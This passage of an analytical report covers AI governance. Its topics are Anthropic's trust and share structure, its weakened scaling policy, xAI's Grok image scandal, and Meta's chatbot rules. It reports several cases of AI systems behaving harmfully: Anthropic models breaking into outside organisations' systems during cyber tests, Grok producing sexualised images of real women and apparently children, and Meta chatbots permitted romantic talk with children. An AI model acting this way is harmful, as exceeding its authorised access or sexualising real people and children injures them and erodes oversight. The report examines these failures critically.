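The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power, but each still owned about 240 million shares at the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. All have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which would leave each with about $4 billion and would not change their votes through Class F. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that a founder could give away as much as 98 per cent and still have a say. The pledge weakens the founders' motive to put the share price first, but it does not make them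 disinterested, as the trustees are supposed to be.

### Whether the trust could replace the chief executive

Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei and the other founders support him. The trust cannot dismiss him itself, but Anthropic's seven-seat board can do so by majority vote. If the trust has filled four seats and all four directors agree, they can remove him as chief executive at a single meeting. If one refuses, the trustees can replace that director and the board can vote again. Amodei would probably remain a director, because the founders can elect the other three members of the board.

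Whether the trust can dismiss the chief executive depends on the fourth seat. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. If the trust can fill only three seats alone, and a board committee must consent to its nominee for the fourth, the committee could refuse and keep the board split three to three. The trust would then have enough votes to block the founders' directors but not to dismiss the chief executive.

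Even with four reliable directors, the trust would face the difficulty that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The directors would need a very serious reason to dismiss Amodei, because his co-founders run much of Anthropic's technical work and could leave with him. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer, Tom Brown is in charge of computing, Sam McCandlish is chief architect, and Christopher Olah leads research into how models work internally. If they left, the new chief executive would have to rebuild the company's scientific leadership while employees watched the value of their shares fall.

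The trust has even less power over a single release. If the founders wanted to sell a new model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees could warn the directors, but they have no known right to stop the release themselves. The model might launch before they could replace directors. Even in safety decisions, Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, while OpenAI Group's directors must disregard those interests.

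The structure works much better if the founders want to delay a model and investors want it released. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors, and Amazon and Google have no votes to add. The founders are therefore well protected from investors who want more profit, but the public has less protection if the founders make a bad decision.

### Who can override the trust

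Critics had doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Fortune (2026) reported on 1 June, nearly five months before Anthropic made its filing public, that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Fried and Reiter, who worry about mission guardians whom nobody can remove, considered this a reason to prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's. Their view has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise damage the company for years. But the trust is supposed to protect the mission from investors, and because a supermajority of them can abolish it,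 it will work mainly against small or divided groups.

The October filing moved this power towards the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, which probably include changes to the trust. On this reading, outside investors can no longer end the trust on their own, so the feature that Fried and Reiter liked is largely gone.

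Employees might refuse to help the founders abolish the trust, which many of them value, and the need to persuade them is a real check on the founders. Anthropic's advertised concern for safety also gave employees a reason to join that was not purely financial. But many own shares, so they and the founders would lose money if the trust held back a profitable product. In 2023 OpenAI's staff supported the chief executive against the board, so it would be unwise to count on Anthropic's staff to support the trust in a similar dispute.

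The founders' advantage is temporary. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. This would remove the votes that founders and employees could have used against the trust. The Class T share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

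After that transition, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. KSL reported that large US companies have mostly abandoned such terms and now elect every director annually. Long terms slow a hostile investor, who would need more than one annual meeting to win all the seats open to ordinary shareholders. Those seats would be a minority of the board while the trust exists.

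Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ends or passes to someone who does not care about the mission. Directors would still have to follow the company's rules on its public benefit purpose. Anthropic describes this as preserving "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The rules are a weaker protection than the trust, because someone would have to persuade a court that the directors had broken them, which Delaware law makes difficult.

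### The safety committee and the "controlled company" exemption

In October 2026 the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs a company that must prove to regulators that its drugs are safe, which is useful experience for judging tests of a risky product. But neither man is an AI specialist. OpenAI's equivalent committee can stop a release, but Anthropic has not said publicly that its committee can.

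Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose may have one. Hastings, the lead independent director, owns a small number of shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million worth in the offering. Any gains in the fund should go to charity, so the purchase would create a weaker conflict than a personal investment, but it would still give him a reason to welcome a higher share price.

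Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, treats a company as "controlled" when one holder can elect most of its directors. The trust can, so Anthropic is exempt from some of the exchange's usual requirements, including a nominating and governance committee of independent directors. Anthropic said it would use the exemption only for that committee, and it put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Exchanges usually grant this exemption on the assumption that a controlling owner can protect its own interests. Anthropic qualifies because it has an independent trust, and it uses the exemption to give an executive, Daniela Amodei, a role in choosing directors who supervise executives. The practical harm may be small, because the trust elects its own directors. But if the committee could reject one of the trust's nominees, the harm would be considerable, because Amodei could then help decide whether the trust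 had enough votes to dismiss her brother.

### Why investors bought shares with so little power

Large investors have long opposed unequal voting rights, mainly because such rights make bad managers hard to remove. Anthropic openly told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. It also warned that its leaders might make decisions that conflicted with the company's financial interests in the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reported a further warning that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult.

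Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Shareholders also have reasons other than profit to want votes. The Straits Times pointed to Meta, whose managers resisted activist shareholders' proposals on children's safety for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Investors sometimes notice a danger that founders prefer to ignore, and if Anthropic's founders ignored one, its public shareholders could complain but would lose every vote.

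Shares with unequal votes have become common anyway. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) found that about 35 per cent of US companies listing in 2025 had them, up from about 10 per cent in 2000, and that the recent growth was concentrated in founder-led technology companies. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, Lichtenberg reported.

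Ritter's comparison doesn't show that weak shareholder rights improve performance. Founders of very promising companies can demand more control because investors are eager to buy, so these companies might have done just as well with ordinary shares. Anthropic also differs from most of the companies compared, because seven people hold the founders' votes and an outside trust elects most of the board.

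Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and Anthropic priced them at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the price rose as high as $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offering price, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026).

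Buyers might have paid more for shares with normal votes, but nobody can observe that price. Still, the sale makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had to choose between protecting its leaders from investors and raising money. It also weakens the case that OpenAI needed to end nonprofit control in 2024 to attract capital, although investors in 2026 were buying into a much larger business, with $16.3 billion of revenue in six months.

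The banks that arranged the offering later used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees, and the founders received most or all of the rest, about $280 million each. With the private sale and the roughly $131 billion it already had, Anthropic would have had around $249 billion, ignoring fees and spending since October. That is enough to refuse almost any single investor. But in the November amendment, Anthropic reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, more than three times that amount. It will need years of fast-growing revenue or further fundraising to meet them.

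The listing also made it easier to sue the directors over how they balance profit and purpose. Shareholders now need only $2 million of stock to sue, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price, compared with about $30 billion in a private company of this size. Most such lawsuits would probably fail, but some shareholders would likely sue if the directors postponed a valuable model.

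## Anthropic's safety commitments under commercial and government pressure

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy implied that it would stop training or selling a model if it could not make the model safe enough. Anthropic dropped this promise almost nine months before its shares began trading. In the week it dropped the promise, it also refused to lift restrictions on the US military's use of its models, and the government punished it for refusing.

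### The Responsible Scaling Policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped the safeguards it required for more dangerous models into AI Safety Levels. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

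If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic had to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, points out that this promise always had an exception. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

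Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to keeping its level 3 protections, which include programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

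Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains two commitments to delay "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay its own models until it could match those measures.

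Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs a year to build the safeguards. It would wait at first, but once a competitor had nearly caught up, it could proceed without the safeguards. If a competitor were only a month behind at the start, the first promise would probably never apply, and a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait mainly when waiting would put it at little competitive disadvantage.

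In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but nonbinding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. By 2 April it had met two, launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on data retention, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). This was a modest start, because launching a project is much easier than making it succeed.

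Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. These reports cover released models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Covering internal models is an improvement, given that the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and under version 3.0 it had to bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covered a highly capable model and the public version omitted information important for judging the risk.

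### Who approved the change

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust had no veto over version 3.0. Its appointees were not yet a majority of the board either, since Anthropic announced that majority only in April. Anthropic did not describe the trustees' advice when it announced the new policy.

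Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, so he was hardly a representative of investors. His account does not suggest that an investor demanded the change. On this evidence, people responsible for Anthropic's mission decided that the drawbacks of keeping one of its promises were too great.

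Version 3.0 also gave the trust the right to approve or reject some Risk Reports. Normally, the chief executive and the scaling officer approve a report and then share it with the board and the trust. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already impose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is the closest the policy comes to giving the trust a veto over a release. The power is fragile because the executives would probably be the first to judge how much the argument mattered, and the board need only consult the trust before removing the rule.

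Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since February. In April it gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes reduced employees' access to these reports. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. In the July 2026 version, it promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

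### Whether a pause by one company would reduce risk

Anthropic argues that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

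Karnofsky adds that a company might have to pause before it could convince anyone of the danger. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

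He also says the old policy made honest assessment harder. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

The argument against one lab pausing alone is much stronger for a pause of years than for one of a few weeks. Karnofsky thought that protecting models from state-backed hackers in the time available might require a pause of years, and the research organisation RAND has said that its highest security standard is not currently possible. By contrast, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

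In this argument, Anthropic also underestimates how much companies influence one another. ChatGPT's release helped persuade Google to merge its AI laboratories, so a leading company that keeps going can make its competitors hurry. Every company can also say that its own pause would achieve nothing, and if all of them believe this, none will stop, even if most would prefer a slower pace. Karnofsky replies that some competitors would exploit any pause, which may be true. In that case governments would have to restrain every company, and Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation.

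Critics of the change say that a promise offers no protection if a company can revise it once it becomes burdensome. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 forum post, had already questioned what such a commitment meant. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company could not update the policy whenever it wanted, because it had to follow a defined process involving the board and the trust. But the company's directors make the decision under that process, and the trust can only advise on it.

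Two changes to the policy support the critics. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic amended the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

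Anthropic continued to examine the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published a report on it, even though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold. But it relaxed a formal requirement that was about to matter.

Such promises give some protection, although critics say they give none. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like the old policy. He is an insider, but he was arguing for replacing that policy and had little reason to exaggerate its success. The policy seems to have worked when its demands were difficult but still let Anthropic train new models. Its promise to pause was always doubtful, because Anthropic might have had to give up its place among the leading developers to keep it.

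Williams and Freund also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and conclude that admitting this is better than retaining a commitment nobody will follow. That is reasonable, but Anthropic could have been honest and still promised more. They suggest minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve models above a certain capability. Either would have been much less burdensome than an indefinite pause.

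### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop the two restrictions.

Hegseth then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Governments normally use such laws against suppliers that might give a foreign adversary access to their systems. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic risked losing much more than its military contract, because companies that sell to the military might also decide to avoid Claude.

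Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He had to show that the sanctions were causing serious harm, so his estimate may be too high. Anthropic still took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The sanctions did not cripple the company, though it might have grown even faster without them.

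In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the sanctions, without finally deciding whether they were lawful. Anthropic had separately challenged the designation under one of the two laws in an appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it. Axios reported that the dispute was still unresolved in early June.

Amodei risked a large loss and a long fight with the government to keep two restrictions, which is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes put a principle ahead of revenue. It is weaker evidence that they would have kept the promise to pause. By refusing Hegseth, Anthropic risked losing the government and some government suppliers as customers, but it could still train models and sell them to everyone else. A long pause would have affected its whole business and let competitors overtake it. The refusal may also have pleased employees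 and customers who opposed military surveillance, whereas few customers would have welcomed Anthropic withholding its best model.

### The pauses in the summer of 2026

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in a post on 31 August. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer probably made these decisions, since the policy gives them the final say over development.

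Outsiders cannot easily tell what the pauses cost Anthropic. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 per cent from the second, but Mowshowitz considered that growth slow by the company's standards. He attributed the slowdown mainly to models that compared poorly with competitors'. A few weeks of paused training might have delayed later improvements, but nobody has shown that the pauses reduced that quarter's sales.

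The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require Anthropic to stop. Version 3.0 had removed references to cyber operations, and the policy's promises to delay depended on competitors. Since April, however, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, and the July version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The summer pauses suggest that Anthropic meant this, but they do not replace the old promise, because managers can still choose not to pause.

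The pauses also show the limits of Anthropic's argument against acting alone. If a company's tests let models escape into other people's systems, stopping the tests protects those people whatever competitors do. The company needs its competitors' cooperation only to reduce risks that the competitors would otherwise create.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He therefore had a financial reason to stay, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as self-interested. But his warning was more about the technology as a whole than about any particular decision by Anthropic's leaders.

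Some who stayed had similar fears. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). He and Coxon seem to have agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about whether to keep working at a company that builds the technology. Anthropic depends on persuading people like them to stay, because its leaders justify building dangerous models partly by the safety research those models make possible.

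In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On 12 September he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for companies to admit embedded evaluators, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI soon made a matching pledge.

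Embedded evaluators do not slow a company down, so Anthropic could accept them without falling behind competitors. They could still help with the problem Karnofsky described, because governments may find a warning more convincing from people who do not profit from the models. Anthropic also promised to publish more about how it uses AI to build its next models.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The release did not contradict Amodei, who had asked the whole industry to slow down together and had not promised to stop alone. But Anthropic had not yet begun the slowdown it was asking others to agree to.

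### What Anthropic told investors about safety and returns

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October share filing to risks, and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

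The filing also says that Anthropic takes a "different approach from that of a typical company". The filing's warning that leaders may act against the company's financial interests would make it harder for shareholders to claim surprise if they sued over a delayed model. But the warning only gives leaders more freedom to accept lower returns. It does not require them to do so or specify how much they would give up for safety.

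Anthropic was more reassuring about profits in the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed in September. It called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, but it also said it believed the market would reward safe and trustworthy systems. Both statements can be true, since customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or damage their files but have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Mowshowitz thought that in the October filing, Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety so that it would look more like a normal company.

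The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Earlier in September, Anthropic had said that about 6 per cent of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. This is hard to compare with OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent, which was not limited to research computing. If research used half of Anthropic's chips, 6 per cent of research computing would be 3 per cent of the total. One week is also a small sample, and outsiders cannot tell from the figure whether the safety teams had asked for more.

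Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to competitors if it fails to do so. A company with that plan would find it very hard to slow down alone, even if its founders control most of the votes.

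Anthropic's computing contracts add to the pressure. The company agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. If it then released no new models for three months, it would still owe about $9.3 billion. It could use the chips to serve existing customers or do safety research, and after the share sale it had enough cash to survive such a delay. A pause lasting years, which Karnofsky feared the old policy might require, would be much harder to afford.

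## xAI and Meta: companies under one person's control

Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta each control most of their company's votes, whereas Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves. Neither xAI nor Meta has a foundation or trust whose job is to put a public purpose first. Employees who disagree with the owner about safety have nobody above him to turn to.

### How xAI gave up its public purpose

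Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and Google. He registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report.

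xAI dropped this status in May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* pointed out. The public found out in August 2025, when CNBC reported on filings that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had uncovered. The group, which has also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, accused xAI of using the status for publicity. A summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion says that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025.

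Keeping the status probably would not have restrained Musk much, because he controlled xAI. The yearly report might have been more useful, since an outside assessor would have had a reason to ask who was checking Grok's output.

### The merger with SpaceX

In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. Musk controlled all three companies. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI's parent company as burdened with billions of dollars of debt and earning little compared with SpaceX. An independent AI company in that position would have had to persuade outside investors to keep funding it, and they might have asked for changes in return, whereas Musk could turn to another company he controlled.

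SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. It expected to raise about $74 billion and to spend part of the money on computing for AI. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A shares, which the public could buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Musk expected to have 82.4 per cent of the votes after the sale, although by the filing's figures he would own a little under half of the shares.

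Class B holders also elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of the Class B shares, so he cannot be removed from either post without his own vote.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to these terms. CII (2026) wrote that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in how SpaceX was run.

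### Warnings about Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could ask Grok to edit photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women and sometimes children. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. It reports that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers for months, in meetings and in writing, that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

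They had specific reasons to worry. X found most child abuse material by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, which a newly edited photograph would not match. One person who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to undress someone had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them.

Musk wanted people to use Grok more. After he left his government job in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI's offices and promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling Grok's training examples, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but had relaxed that rule by the summer. It also released a flirtatious companion character, Ani, which was instructed to keep users' attention.

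A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok, and that shortly before the scandal he held a meeting at which he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on its image and video generator. Gold reported in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that three people who had worked on safety announced their departures at around that time. One was the head of product safety, and the other two led teams that shaped Grok's reasoning and behaviour. The timing is suggestive, but none of them is known to have left because of the image tool.

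Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company. But the Post and CNN described the same attitude, and Musk had praised Grok's "spicy mode" in public. There is no sign that an investor asked for looser rules. Musk seems to have wanted them partly to attract users and partly because he had promised an AI that would not be censored to fit other companies' politics. From his point of view, looser rules may have served xAI's mission as well as its growth.

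xAI had few people who could have argued with him. For most of 2025 its AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. X's safety staff had little or no say over what Grok posted, and some found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. The two companies had merged in March, so the owner was the first person with clear authority over both the tool and the network that spread its images.

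### The release and its effects

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X and let anyone with an account use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre is not a neutral observer, because X sued it in 2023 over earlier research and lost.

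AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, looked at more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images that showed people, 53 per cent showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing. AI Forensics judged that 2 per cent of images showed people aged 18 or younger. Neither group could know the true age of everyone pictured, and many of the images were probably legal. But even if the centre's estimate for children was ten times too high, Grok would still have made about 2,300 such images in less than two weeks.

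Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can build a filter that checks whether a picture includes a child. He added that filters slow down answers, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. These drawbacks are ordinary in safety work, and xAI's competitors were already accepting them.

When CNN asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said that he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that if someone tricked Grok, the company fixed the problem at once. The complaint also covered images of children in bikinis and sexual poses, which his answer about nudity did not address.

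On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. Critics called this "insulting", and some said that xAI was now charging for abuse (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and on 12 January the British media regulator opened a formal investigation. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers (ForkLog, *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok*). The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

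About two weeks of public anger and government pressure led xAI to add these limits, after months of internal warnings had failed to. The delay looks like a choice, because xAI added them within days once Musk wanted them or felt he had to accept them.

The scandal did not obviously hurt Grok commercially at first. Its average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72 per cent higher than in the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its app ranking. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) says that SpaceX later set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from litigation. SpaceX also warned investors that inquiries into the images could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. It still listed "Spicy" mode among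 Grok's features, and told investors that the mode might produce "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*.

Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union all opened investigations in January but moved slowly after that. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the British regulator's page on the case, still listed it as open in October. Ofcom had decided to focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it had acknowledged that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots.

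The European Union changed its law before it finished its case. In December 2026, in response to the Grok images, it banned AI tools that create sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle questioned whether Europe needed more rules or just had to enforce its existing ones. She argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that the existing law on large platforms should have helped to prevent the scandal. Her argument has some force, because a ban that regulators take a year to enforce would not have protected anyone that January.

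### Meta's product reviews and chatbot rules

Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, though he owns less than 15 per cent of its shares. Like Musk, he holds most of a class of stock with ten votes a share. Meta funds an Oversight Board that can overturn its decisions about individual posts, but the board has no power over which AI models Meta releases.

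For years, Meta's staff reviewed new features for risks to privacy, young people and society, and a product team usually needed the reviewers' approval before launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met them.

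Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated problems. That is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the system can tell which cases are low-risk. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Reviewers also lost the ability to delay a launch by withholding approval. An engineer who wants to ship a feature has less reason to describe its dangers fully on a form than a reviewer has to look for them.

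In December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or how harmful scam advertisements were on its platforms. It pointed to evidence that the risk had stayed much the same through four yearly reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The Commission opened the case in April 2024, before NPR reported on the automation plan, so the finding is better evidence of Meta's habits than of the effect of replacing reviewers with software.

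Human approval did not always help either. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

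Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, but the people responsible for policy had approved them. Those people may have missed a few lines in a long document, or they may have accepted examples that an outsider would have rejected at once. Either way, the failure differed from the one at xAI, where safety staff objected and managers ignored them.

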